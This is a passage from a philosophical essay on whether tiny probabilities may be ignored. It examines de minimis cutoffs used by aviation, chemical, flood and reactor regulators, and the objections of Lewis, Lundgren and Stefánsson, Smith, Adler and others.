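On Adler's broad definition, the target is a de minimis cutoff. But the FAA lowers the threshold as the harm grows. A failure that would cause passengers distress or minor injuries may have a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000 per hour. If it could cause a few serious injuries or a death, the limit is about 1 in 10 million, and for multiple deaths it is one in a billion. A probability discounter's threshold would stay the same throughout. (The scale does stop there, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill five hundred.)

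The FAA also refuses to rely on small probabilities alone. Designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability," and ensure that the failure cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. The FAA makes exceptions if the failure would be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions, or if it is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

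### An argument in the opposite direction

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis uses precautions like these to argue against ignoring small chances. Lewis, who works on reducing risks to humanity's survival, had heard people say that if such a risk were only 1 in 1,000, working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He replies that people routinely guard against chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and that most of us consider this prudent.

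Lewis's main example is engine failure. By his rough figures, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and far fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. The most recent such crashes he could find were from the 1990s. Yet airliners can fly and land with one engine out, pilots practice engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during takeoff. Each precaution removes only part of a risk that is already tiny, and a pilot who skipped the planning would probably cope anyway. Lewis makes the same point about building inspectors, who work to prevent collapses that may happen less than once per million buildings per year.

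All this work would be pointless if chances near one in a million carried no weight, and it clearly isn't pointless. Lewis argues that even if airlines spend too much on safety, their mistake is in misjudging the costs and benefits, and nobody could have ruled out the spending in advance just because the probability was small.

If this argument is sound, it refutes the third step of the argument from regulators' cutoffs, as well as Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. It does not refute Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, because Lewis claims only that chances of one in a million or more should count. He thinks 1 in 10 billion may well be small enough to raise Pascal's problem.

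But a discounter with a higher threshold can accept the precautions too, because flights repeat. Suppose that planning for an engine failure prevents a crash on one flight in ten million. Buffon would ignore so small a chance on a single flight. Over a career of 10,000 flights, the chance that planning prevents a crash is about 1 in 1,000, which is above his threshold. Boeing counts 33.1 million jet departures in 2025. Across all of them, planning would prevent about three crashes, with about a 96 percent chance of preventing at least one. A regulator who requires every pilot to plan for engine failure will therefore almost certainly prevent deaths, and doesn't need to give weight to any tiny probability.

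Lewis recognizes this difficulty. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. At one crossing a day for seventy years, the chance rises to about 18 percent. He therefore suggests that a risk is large enough to count if its probability is at least one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. A discounter who considers the total risk can agree with him about pilots and roads.

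Repetition therefore weakens both arguments from what regulators do. The EPA and FDA permit small individual risks that can add up to almost certain deaths, so their tolerance is not evidence that people may ignore a disaster that will probably never happen. Nor is aviation regulators' strictness evidence that people must take such a disaster into account, since the small hourly risks they forbid would add up to almost certain crashes. Settling the matter would require a case in which the total probability is tiny, and asteroid defense, another of Lewis's examples, comes closer to this.

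Lewis's argument still leaves the discounter with a problem. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one in 4.8 million. A discounter who applied a threshold of one in a million to each flight separately would have treated every flight as certain to be safe. To avoid this, the discounter has to say whether the threshold applies to a single flight, a pilot's career or a year of flights across the industry.

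### Hundreds of chemicals below the line

Agencies that exempt small risks one at a time face the same problem. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, warns that the cutoff an agency announces can differ greatly from the risk it ends up allowing. He thinks cutoffs usually do some good, or at least no harm, because they keep people from wasting effort on trivial risks. But he argues that one should judge a cutoff by all the risks that accumulate under it over time, because each exemption may look reasonable on its own.

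Suppose an agency exempts 500 chemicals, each of which adds one in a million to a person's lifetime cancer risk. Each exemption meets a standard that looks strict, but if the risks simply add, someone exposed to all 500 chemicals has an extra risk of about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher than the standard. Across 230 million such people, that means about 115,000 extra cancers over a lifetime, or more than 1,600 a year.

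An agency can guard against small risks adding up by limiting their total. The US National Academies note that a cutoff is usually applied to each chemical, but that other approaches apply it to a group, such as all the chemicals a single facility releases or all those in drinking water. They also note that the FDA accounts for accumulation by setting stringent criteria for each substance.

The British officials who certified Concorde went further by choosing a limit for all the systems together and dividing it by an assumed number of possible types of catastrophic failure. A chemical regulator could do the same. If the total for 100 chemicals were one in a million, each chemical's share would be 1 in 100 million, which is Mantel and Bryan's original figure. But the regulator would have to guess how many chemicals companies will eventually sell. The aviation figure also depends on a guess.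 If an airliner has 300 such types of failure, the limit allows three times as many accidents as the officials intended.

### Five hundred towns and one chemical

In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson use the problem of accumulation to object to cutoffs in general. They start from Martin Peterson's suggestion that the threshold is vague. Peterson sees no reason why we should ignore a lifetime risk of exactly one in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Still, he thinks some risks, such as 1 in a trillion, are clearly small enough to ignore.

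Lundgren and Stefánsson object that even this depends on how many people bear the risk. In a world of 10^20 people, a 1 in a trillion risk to each would mean 100 million expected deaths. In a group of 100 people, a 1 in 10,000 risk to each would mean 0.01 expected deaths. They conclude that no single threshold could suit both cases, so the threshold has to vary with the situation.

Suppose, then, that a community may ignore a risk of 10^−n or less if it falls on no more than m people. Lundgren and Stefánsson leave n and m open, but suppose n = 6 and m = 10,000. Imagine a country of five million people who live in 500 towns of 10,000 each. A new chemical gives every resident a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each town meets both conditions, so its council ignores the chemical. The chance that somebody in a given town dies is about 1 percent. In the whole country, however, the expected number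 of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is above 99 percent.

If the councils are right to apply the rule town by town, a country can ignore a risk that will almost certainly kill someone. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this defeats the purpose of a cutoff, which is to set aside risks that almost certainly make no difference.

If the rule applies only to the country as a whole, the decision maker has to consider the entire population over time, including the effects of other chemicals that companies may introduce later. An ordinary regulator cannot do this, and even a perfect reasoner could not without predicting the future. Adler had mentioned saving effort as a possible justification for a cutoff, but a cutoff that requires so much information would not save effort. If people may apply the rule at either level, it will imply both that they should ignore the chemical and that they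 should not.

Someone who maximizes expected utility has less trouble here, because expected values add. Suppose again that preventing a death is worth $10 million. The expected number of deaths in each town is 0.01, so removing the chemical is worth $100,000 to the town. For the country it is worth 500 times as much, $50 million. If removal costs $60,000 per town, the councils and the national government will both decide to remove it. If the cost can't be divided by town, the councils would have to decide together. The number of other dangerous chemicals in use makes no difference, as long as their effects are separate. But a discounter must know which other risks to add to this one before deciding whether it counts at all.

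Lundgren and Stefánsson may exaggerate how hard it is to apply a cutoff to a total. Aviation regulators do this with one rough guess. But their guess is about a single machine whose designers know all its parts, and they use the result to limit risk, without treating anything below the limit as having zero probability.

### Does better evidence rescue the cutoff?

Aven and Seif (2022) defend cutoffs against this criticism in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, describing them as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice." They observe that the debate has mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and they also consider approaches that account for the uncertainty behind a probability.

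We can assign the same probability to two events with very different confidence. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The chance of heads on the next toss is one half for both, but the evidence about the first coin is much better. A defender of cutoffs could therefore add a knowledge threshold, so that people may ignore an improbable harm only if they have strong enough evidence that it is improbable.

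Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, reply by clarifying their dilemma. They had already argued in 2020 that the same problems arise at any level of knowledge at which the cutoff applies. In the 500 towns, for example, even if scientists knew that the chemical's risk was exactly one in a million, each council would still ignore it, and somebody would still almost certainly die.

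A knowledge threshold is sensible for agencies, because a low estimate based on poor data may be badly wrong. But it would not let a discounter ignore the mugger in Pascal's mugging, since Pascal has no data on such offers.

### Two kinds of playground paint

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise another objection that doesn't depend on risks adding up. In their example, a risk analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks alone. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The table ranks the possible outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

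| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3: a child with the rare condition uses the playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe paint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint with the chemical | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the probability of State 3 is below the discounting threshold, a discounter leaves out the last column and judges the paints equally good. But the safe paint is at least as good in every state and better in State 3, so it is better overall by the principle of dominance. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that no good rule for handling risk should violate this principle. They also say that a discounter would have no reason to take a precaution against State 3 even if it were free.

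Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers two replies. (He is not the N. J. J. Smith who defends ignoring small probabilities on grounds of precision.) The first is to accept the result. If the analyst may ignore State 3, the analyst may also regard the paints as equivalent. The second is to use expected utility to break ties. The analyst compares the paints without State 3, finds them equal, and then puts State 3 back to choose between them. The analyst therefore chooses the safe paint, and the same method prevents anyone from choosing a dominated option.

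The tie-breaker satisfies dominance, but it stops working once the safe paint costs a cent more. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 million chance that the other paint kills a child. At $10 million per death prevented, avoiding that chance is worth ten cents. The options are no longer tied, because the riskier paint is a cent cheaper in the states that the discounter still counts. The discounter could therefore refuse to spend one cent on a benefit worth ten. The discounter also couldn't object that the risk was too troublesome to calculate, since the analyst already knows the price and the probability.

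### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith (2022) does not think saving effort is the main reason to ignore small risks. His paper *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* points to two preferences that many people share. They would not kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache. Yet they would drive to a pharmacy to cure one friend's headache, even though the drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone.

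If every headache is equally bad, an expected utility maximizer can have the first preference only by treating a death as infinitely bad. But then any chance of death is an infinite expected loss, so the drive would be wrong. Someone who may ignore the risk of a fatal accident can have both preferences. Regulators' cutoffs need a different explanation, however, because agencies that weigh deaths against the cost of preventing them do not treat a death as infinitely bad.

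Smith recognizes that a probability threshold has a problem of its own, because whether a risk counts can depend on how it is described. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000 and a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, split evenly between two types. A homeowner who considers asbestos in general must take the risk into account, but one who considers each type separately may ignore both, since each has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being present.

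His solution is to ignore possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would call for a special explanation if they happened. If a bus ride that normally takes twenty minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a traffic jam. If a poker opponent gets a better hand, no special explanation is needed, even if the hand was unlikely. The abnormality of two possibilities does not add up as their probabilities do. Finding asbestos of either type is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type. Whether the homeowner may ignore the risk therefore does not depend on how it is described.

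But this solution has an awkward consequence for repeated risks. If a crash would be equally abnormal on every flight, then a crash somewhere in the world this year is no less abnormal than a crash on one particular flight. So the pilot of that flight may ignore the possibility of a crash only if a regulator may ignore it for all 38.7 million flights, several of which will almost certainly end in a fatal accident. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) similarly argue, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, that harm can be abnormal and yet common, so Smith's theory may let people ignore a high probability that someone will die.

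They also give medical examples. Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are abnormal conditions that can kill, but doctors can treat both cheaply, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, it may take a special explanation for the patient not to have the disease. Lundgren and Stefánsson respond with Lyme disease, which may have no clear symptoms early on. Smith accepts this case. He thinks that if he is planning a trip and has no symptoms or known tick bite, he may ignore the possibility that Lyme disease will spoil it.

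Lundgren and Stefánsson also disagree with Smith about radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. They think Smith's theory allows people to ignore the worst cases, because very high levels are both the most abnormal and the most dangerous. Smith answers that low average levels do not make a high reading abnormal, because a reading does not need a special explanation just for being statistically unusual. A high level would be abnormal if someone had thoroughly tested the materials and found them safe.

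This reply separates Smith's theory from regulators' cutoffs. A cancer limit of one in a million is statistical, and Smith holds that a low probability does not by itself make a harm abnormal. The FAA's rules for single failures are closer to his theory, since the agency may dismiss a failure because it is physically implausible, but not solely because its probability is low.

Smith agrees that his theory sometimes allows people to ignore extremely severe possibilities, and he thinks this is correct. He borrows a case from Dylan Balfour in which a shopper chooses between two grocery stores. The route to the nearer and cheaper store passes some diplomatic buildings. Taking that route slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which could keep the envoy from urgent negotiations and so lead to nuclear war. If the shopper considers this possibility, it may outweigh distance and price.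 Smith finds it absurd that the shopper should have to choose the farther store for this reason.

The example supports discounting more directly than any cancer limit does, because the total probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. But that support comes from our reaction to the shopper, and no regulator has ever had to rule on such a case.

### Discounting only the extremes

Tail discounting still uses a probability threshold but applies it to groups of outcomes. An agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. Starting from each end, the agent sets aside outcomes while their combined probability stays below the threshold, then calculates expected utility from the rest.

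Tail discounting avoids a serious problem with ignoring outcomes one by one. Imagine a free lottery ticket that will certainly win one of a million different prizes, from $1 to $1 million, each equally likely. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a simple discounter would ignore every prize and have nothing left to evaluate. A tail discounter would ignore only the 999 smallest and the 999 largest prizes, and value the ticket at about $500,000. In the St. Petersburg game, the same threshold removes payouts of $2,048 and above, so the game is worth about $10. Tail discounting also handles the asbestos case. If the two types are equally harmful, they sit next to each other on the list and their probabilities combine.

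Other problems remain. Cancer from the playground paint falls in the worst tail, so the two paints still get the same score. The agent still has to decide whether to list the outcomes of one flight or a year's flights.

Pietro Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises a general difficulty for ignoring improbable outcomes. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and intuitively people shouldn't ignore any of them. Anyone who wants to ignore some improbable outcomes therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to keep. Cibinel argues that any such procedure will either give verdicts as fanatical as those of expected utility theory or lead to circular preferences.

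A procedure could become fanatical if, for instance, it let an agent keep any improbable outcome belonging to a broad group that is probable as a whole. In the St. Petersburg game, the group "payouts above $2" has a probability of one half, so every payout in the group would count, and the expected payout would again be infinite.

Circular preferences can arise if an agent ignores small *differences* in risk. Suppose an airline ignores any difference below one in a million per flight. It can buy an airplane with two backup systems, one or none. Each backup costs $100 per flight and reduces the chance of a crash by 0.6 in a million. The airline prefers one backup to two, because it saves $100 and ignores the extra risk. For the same reason, it prefers none to one. But the difference in risk between none and two is 1.2 in a million, which is too large to ignore. If a crash would cost $2 billion,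 having no backups saves $200 per flight but adds an expected loss of $2,400, so the airline prefers two to none. It could pay to switch airplanes three times and end up with the one it started with.

A tail discounter avoids this circle by giving each airplane a single score. If the only possible cause of a crash is one that backups guard against, the airplane with one backup ranks first, because its crash risk of 0.6 in a million falls in the ignored tail. The airplane with two backups ranks second and the one with none last. So the airline would keep one backup and remove the other, although each costs $100 and reduces the expected loss by $1,200.

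Tail discounting gives each option a single score, so it cannot rank options in a circle. Cibinel's argument would therefore leave it open to the charge of fanaticism. The charge has some basis for probabilities just above the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and utility has no upper limit, a 2 in a million chance of a large enough prize still beats any guaranteed good.

### What an agency can fix and a theory cannot

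Several of these problems are tolerable for agencies because an agency can accept a risk without treating it as zero. Permitting both playground paints does not imply that they are equally good, and the agency can still advise schools to buy the safer one. The dominance objection applies to an agency only if the agency ignores small risks when comparing products.

A somewhat arbitrary cutoff does little harm in a regulation. Agencies need to draw a line somewhere, and when the stakes are one person's illness, a chemical just above the line is hardly worse than one just below it. The exact cutoff matters much more for a theory that uses the same one whatever the stakes. When everyone on Earth is at risk, a tiny change in the probability could determine whether thousands of expected deaths count under the theory or are ignored.

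Accumulation is a practical problem for agencies because they make many decisions and companies can adapt to the rules. A manufacturer might remove safety features one at a time, each with an effect below the cutoff. The agency can respond by comparing every new design with the original instead of the latest, or by periodically reviewing the total risk from its exemptions. If that total is small, Mumpower's test gives the agency a good defense of its cutoff. A discounter facing a single tiny chance of an enormous loss cannot use this defense, because that one chance may outweigh all the small risks an agency has exempted.

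## Flood levees and unlikely models: cutoffs that save work

Limits on chemicals and airliner failures mostly determine what an agency will permit. Other cutoffs remove improbable events from the calculation, which is closer to what a probability discounter does. Adler's examples are flood levees and models of how chemicals cause harm. He argues that such cutoffs would make no sense for a perfect reasoner, and that officials can defend them, if at all, only by pointing to human limitations.

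### The 100-year flood

The 100-year flood at a given place is one so large that a bigger flood has only a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. According to Adler, the US Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to protect settled areas from it. The engineers estimate the size of that flood, design a levee that will almost certainly hold it back, and ignore anything larger. The Corps traditionally added three feet to the levee's height because a smaller flood may still spill over if conditions in the channel are unusual.

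The floods that the engineers ignore are not very improbable. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one larger flood in thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. Even Buffon would take these floods into account, because their yearly probability is a hundred times his threshold of 1 in 10,000.

To see what the rule can miss, suppose raising a town's levee to hold back the 500-year flood would cost another $5 million. The yearly probability of a flood that only the higher levee would stop is 1 percent minus 0.2 percent, or 0.8 percent. If such a flood would do $100 million of damage, the extra height saves an average of $800,000 a year and pays for itself in a little over six years. If the levee instead protects only farmland, and such a flood would do $1 million of damage, the extra height saves an average of $8,000 a year and is a waste of money.

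An engineer who designs every levee for the 100-year flood never makes this comparison. To make it, the engineer would have to estimate how often floods of each size occur, how deep the water would be and what it would destroy, for several levee heights. That work would be worthwhile for the town but not for the farmland.

The Corps takes some account of the stakes. Adler reports that levees around urban areas typically have to withstand the "standard project flood," the worst that engineers can reasonably expect in the region, in practice roughly the 500-year flood. The Corps therefore ignores a smaller range of floods where more people and property are at risk, whereas a discounter would use the same probability threshold everywhere.

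### Unlikely models of harm

The evidence about a chemical often comes only from high doses, so scientists can draw many different curves through the same data. Each curve is a model of how the risk depends on the dose. A Bayesian analyst gives each model a probability and averages the risks the models imply, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose an analyst considers three models for a chemical that reaches a million people:

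| Model | Probability that it is true | Each person's cancer risk if it is true | Contribution to expected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless at low doses | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly harmful | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Very harmful | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The expected number of cancers is 11, and the last model, which is the least likely, accounts for 10 of them. If the analyst leaves out that model as too unlikely and scales up the other two probabilities, the expected number falls to about 1.

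Yet Adler thinks an analyst has to leave out some models. There are infinitely many possible curves, and a reasonable person would give some probability to a very large number of them. Each additional model requires more calculation, and some also require new data. For example, if one model implies that the chemical harms only people with a certain gene, the analyst has to find out how common the gene is.

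This example is weaker evidence about regulators than the levees are, because leading US health and safety agencies have generally resisted the Bayesian approach, which is more common among researchers who study regulation. Leaving out models also may not involve a threshold. When an analyst works with three models, most of the others usually never came to mind, so the analyst didn't reject them as too improbable. But a discounter says that people may ignore a possibility even after they have considered it and estimated its probability.

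### What a perfect reasoner would do

Adler first considers an ideal decision maker, who can reason without limit but doesn't know everything. This person assigns consistent probabilities to every possible history of the universe, can deduce any mathematical truth, and calculates instantly, using no resources. Suppose the person wants to do as much good as possible for human well-being. They score each possible history by how good it is, and the score may reflect how fairly well-being is distributed as well as how much of it there is. They then choose the policy with the highest expected social welfare, which is expected utility with social welfare in place of utility.

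Take any event O, such as a flood that overtops a levee. The expected social welfare of policy A splits into a part in which O happens and a part in which it does not:

ESW(A) = p × W(O) + (1 − p) × W(not O)

Here p is the probability of O under policy A, W(O) is the expected welfare if O happens, and W(not O) is the expected welfare if it does not. As p falls, the weight on W(O) falls in proportion, without suddenly dropping to zero at any probability, and the weight on W(not O) rises by the same amount.

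Suppose the flood would cause a loss of $100 million. It lowers expected welfare by $1 million if its probability is 1 percent, by $100 if it is one in a million, and by 10 cents if it is one in a billion. A discounter with a threshold of one in a million would count the full $100 at the threshold and nothing just below it. That drop is small, but it grows with the stakes. If the event would kill eight billion people, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, the drop is $80 billion.

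Adler argues that an ideal decision maker has no reason to use a cutoff just because it might give nearly the right answer in most cases, since they can work out the exact answer without any effort. He says the same of people who care only about health, because they can replace welfare with health in the formula and split it the same way.

Adler also considers contractarian theories, which base morality on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In John Harsanyi's version, the parties maximize expected utility, so they have no reason to adopt a cutoff. In John Rawls's version, they choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is, so a tiny chance of catastrophe could determine their choice. Adler leaves open what the parties would choose if they were altruistic, or if they were agreeing on general rules instead of particular policies.

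The formula shows that cutoffs don't follow from the ordinary goal of promoting welfare or health. It doesn't refute probability discounting, because discounters reject expected utility theory for tiny probabilities and so reject the formula too. (In 2007 Adler wrote that nobody who judges actions by their consequences had produced a real competitor to the theory.) But the argument weakens the case for using regulators' cutoffs as evidence for discounting. If human limitations are enough to explain the cutoffs, they give us no reason to think that a perfect reasoner would ignore tiny probabilities.

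### A bomb that will almost certainly not explode

A theory of rights looks more promising as a defense of cutoffs. On such a theory, some actions wrong a person even if they do more good than harm overall, and a driver plausibly does not wrong a pedestrian by exposing her to a minute risk. Adler tests this idea with a case in which someone plays Russian roulette on another person for thrills, using a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb explodes and kills the victim, the player has surely wronged them, although the risk was far below any agency's cutoff.

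The example is convincing, but it may depend more on the player's purpose than on the probability. At $10 million per death prevented, preventing a 1 in 10 million risk of death is worth $1. Most people would condemn the game even if the player would have paid $5 for the thrill, but they would not condemn someone who imposed the same risk by driving to a restaurant. Someone who believes in rights could therefore ignore tiny risks unless a person imposes them deliberately.

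Adler anticipates this reply. He thinks ordinary risky acts are permissible because of their benefits, and that a threshold is a poor substitute for considering those benefits. He imagines a chemical that is harmless except to people with a very rare mutation. One form makes them die early. Another does too, but greatly improves their health until then. Suppose a polluter releases one of these forms and someone with the mutation dies. If there is a threshold and the mutation is rare enough, the polluter has done nothing wrong, whichever form it was. Adler thinks a believer in rights should say that releasing the form with no benefits was wrong.

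Adler prefers the view of the philosopher David McCarthy that any risk of death, however small, infringes a person's rights, but large enough expected benefits can justify the infringement. His example is a factory process that causes ten extra deaths a year and saves $70 million. If each death counts as a loss of $6 million, the benefits are only slightly greater than the $60 million cost, which is not enough to justify infringing people's rights. If the risks were a hundred times smaller and the savings stayed the same, the benefits would be about 117 times the cost, and the process might be permissible. But if the savings also shrank a hundredfold, the process would be wrong again, even though nobody's risk would be above one in a million.

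Defenders of cutoffs have also argued that nobody could prove that such a small risk had caused a particular death. Adler answers that such proof matters more to courts, which deal with deaths after they happen, than to regulators, who try to prevent them. Whether a cause can be proved also doesn't depend on the size of the risk. An improbable cause of death may leave a clear trace, while a source that raises someone's chance of cancer from 20 to 30 percent may leave none.

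Absolutists about rights are harder for Adler to answer. They hold that no benefit can justify violating a duty such as the duty not to kill, so they cannot weigh the benefits of driving against the risk of killing someone. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why many of them have turned to thresholds. If they treated a killing as infinitely bad, they could not take even a short trip by car. If they instead put the duty first and used benefits only to break ties, they would always have to choose the act with the smallest risk of killing and, in Shelly Kagan's words, "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move." A threshold would let them ignore small risks and live normally.

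Adler objects that a threshold of one in a million might not help absolutists, since he thinks his own driving carries at least that much risk of killing a pedestrian and himself. Absolutists could choose a higher threshold, but Barrington points out that people who ignore a possibility also ignore how bad it is. Someone with a threshold of one in a million would be indifferent between a 1 in 2 million chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing everyone on Earth.

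Barrington proposes that absolutists instead first reject any act whose expected "duty value" is too low, then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. Suppose each killing has a duty value of −1, these values add up, and the lower limit is −0.001. An act may then carry up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, but only up to a 1 in 8 trillion chance of killing eight billion. The rule lets absolutists take small risks, and the probability they may accept falls as the number of potential victims rises.

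### Limited reasoners and imperfect officials

Officials cannot do what an ideal decision maker does because, as Adler points out, a human brain couldn't store even one complete history of the universe. They have to simplify, as economists do when they study taxes and assume that a person's well-being depends only on consumption and leisure. A cutoff is another simplification, and Adler thinks some cutoffs are probably justified for this reason.

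Suppose a quick estimate of a chemical's risk costs $50,000 and a full analysis costs $1 million. An agency that fully analyzes 100 chemicals spends $100 million. If it makes quick estimates first and 90 of the chemicals fall below its cutoff, it spends $5 million on the estimates and $10 million on full analyses of the other ten, which saves $85 million.

But saving effort isn't enough to justify a cutoff. An agency would save even more by flipping a coin, or by ignoring every cancer risk below 1 in 10. The agency needs to know whether the effort saved is worth the resulting mistakes, and Adler argues that nobody has a good general method for finding out. To compare a full analysis with a shortcut by calculating the expected welfare of each, an official would have to know which policy the full analysis would recommend. That requires carrying out the full analysis, so the shortcut would no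 longer save any effort.

Economists have a method for deciding whether to pay for more information, but Adler thinks it doesn't solve this problem. The official lists the possible results of a study, works out the best policy for each result, and checks whether the expected improvement is worth the price. The method accounts for the cost of experiments and observations, but it assumes that the calculations take little effort.

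Agencies can partly overcome this difficulty by learning from experience. An agency that had exempted 500 chemicals could choose 20 at random, analyze them fully, and see how much harm its cutoff had allowed. This would reveal a very bad cutoff, though it would not settle every question about the right one. The method works because the agency makes many similar decisions, so it would be of little use for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

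Adler's other possible defense of cutoffs is that officials don't always try to do the right thing. They may favor the companies they regulate or follow their own mistaken idea of the public interest. Lawmakers might therefore give them a simple rule, even if a conscientious official would do better without it. A speed limit is this kind of rule, because a court can easily check whether a car was going faster than 55 miles per hour.

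Adler doubts that cutoffs have this advantage. Phrases such as "reasonably certain" are too vague to constrain anyone, and experts regularly dispute the calculations behind a number such as one in a million. An inspector can easily measure a levee's height, but the size of the 100-year flood is an estimate that an official could bias in either direction. Even where a simple rule does keep officials honest, someone with good motives wouldn't need it.

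### When a study is worth its cost

An invented illustration shows what kind of cutoff the need to save effort can support. Suppose that a study of some hazard costs $1 million, and that if the danger is real, the study will reveal it in time to avert the whole loss at no further cost. The study is worth its price if the probability of the loss multiplied by its size is more than $1 million. The break-even probability is therefore

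p = cost of the study ÷ size of the loss

If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the results are as follows:

| Lives at stake | Size of the loss | Skip the study if the probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80 billion |

A one-in-a-million chance is far too small to justify the study if one life is at stake. If everyone on Earth is at risk, the same chance means an expected loss of $80 billion, or 80,000 times the price of the study. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as how likely the study is to avert the loss. If that likelihood were only 1 in 100, each break-even probability would be a hundred times higher, and the study would never be worthwhile for a single life. The break-even probability would still be inversely proportional to the number of lives at stake.

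An official can often apply this rule with very rough estimates, since it hardly matters whether the expected loss is $10 or $1,000 when the study costs $1 million. Close cases are harder because they require better estimates, which also take effort to produce, so Adler's problem returns.

In effect, the rule is a cutoff for expected loss instead of probability. According to *Against the de minimis principle*, Joseph Fiksel proposed a cutoff of this type in 1985. Lundgren and Stefánsson think their objections apply to it too, and their objection that small risks add up does apply. In the earlier example of 500 towns exposed to one chemical, the expected loss was $100,000 in each town, so no town should pay $1 million for a study. But the expected loss across the country was $50 million, and a single study would serve every town. To use the rule correctly, an official must look beyond one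 town and add up the losses that the same study could prevent. That is still easier than predicting every risk the population will ever face.

### The discounter's reply

A discounter can object that every real decision maker has limited time, memory and intelligence, so a theory of rational choice for real agents may include thresholds. It would be odd to call people irrational for failing to do a calculation that no human could complete. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, it is controversial how far such limits should shape philosophical theories, so Adler cannot just assume that the theory for ideal agents is the one that matters.

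Some discounters would not want to use this reply, because if thresholds are only a concession to human weakness, a better reasoner should rely on them less. N. J. J. Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), for example, defends a permission to ignore improbable outcomes that extends to ideal reasoners.

Still, suppose the discounter is right that a theory for limited agents needs thresholds. If the reason is that thinking takes time and effort, the threshold should depend on what the thinking could save, as in the table. A limited agent who knows that eight billion lives are at stake can easily see that the matter deserves more attention than one life would. But Monton's threshold is the same whatever the stakes.

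A fixed threshold makes sense for someone who can't tell how much is at stake. An official with thousands of reports to read might ignore every hazard with a probability below one in a million, because it would take too long to find out how bad each one could be. The best threshold would then depend on how bad such hazards usually are. Once the official learns that one of them could kill everyone on Earth, he or she no longer has a reason to treat it like the rest.

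The discounter might argue instead that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities. Few of us could say whether a remote disaster has a chance of 1 in a trillion or 1 in a quadrillion. But if it would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is $80,000 at the first probability and $80 at the second. Rounding both probabilities down to zero is simple, but so is rounding both up to 1 in a trillion, and poor judgment alone is no reason to prefer one over the other. When the possible loss is very large, poor judgment may be a reason to look for better evidence.

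Some thresholds are so low that the effort of thinking about a smaller chance would justify ignoring it, even if it were a chance of everyone's death. At Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of about $40. Anyone who would spend more than $40 worth of time considering it could reasonably ignore it, whether or not they accept probability discounting. But this counts only people who are alive now. If the disaster would also prevent the lives of 10 quadrillion future people, and each life counts the same, the expected loss rises to about $50 million. A $1 million study that could prevent the disaster would then be well worth paying for, and a discounter who refused would need a reason other than saving effort.

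## Reactors and chemical plants: stricter limits for accidents that kill many

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have to consider accidents that would kill ten people as well as ones that would kill a thousand, and several have said how much rarer the larger accidents should be.

### How to read a group-risk curve

These limits apply to societal risk, which planners often call group risk. Analysts show it as a curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. (For accidents this rare, the frequency is almost the same as the probability of at least one in a year.)

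Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Explosion | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 |
| Gas cloud | 2,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 |

All three would kill at least 10 people, so F for 10 deaths is the sum of the three frequencies, 111 in a million. Only the explosion and the gas cloud would kill at least 100, so F for 100 deaths is 11 in a million. For 1,000 deaths, it is 1 in a million.

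Officials plot the plant's curve on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, and they draw the limit as a straight line. The plant meets the limit if its whole curve lies on or below the line. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls tenfold if the line's slope is −1 and a hundredfold if it is −2.

### The Dutch criterion

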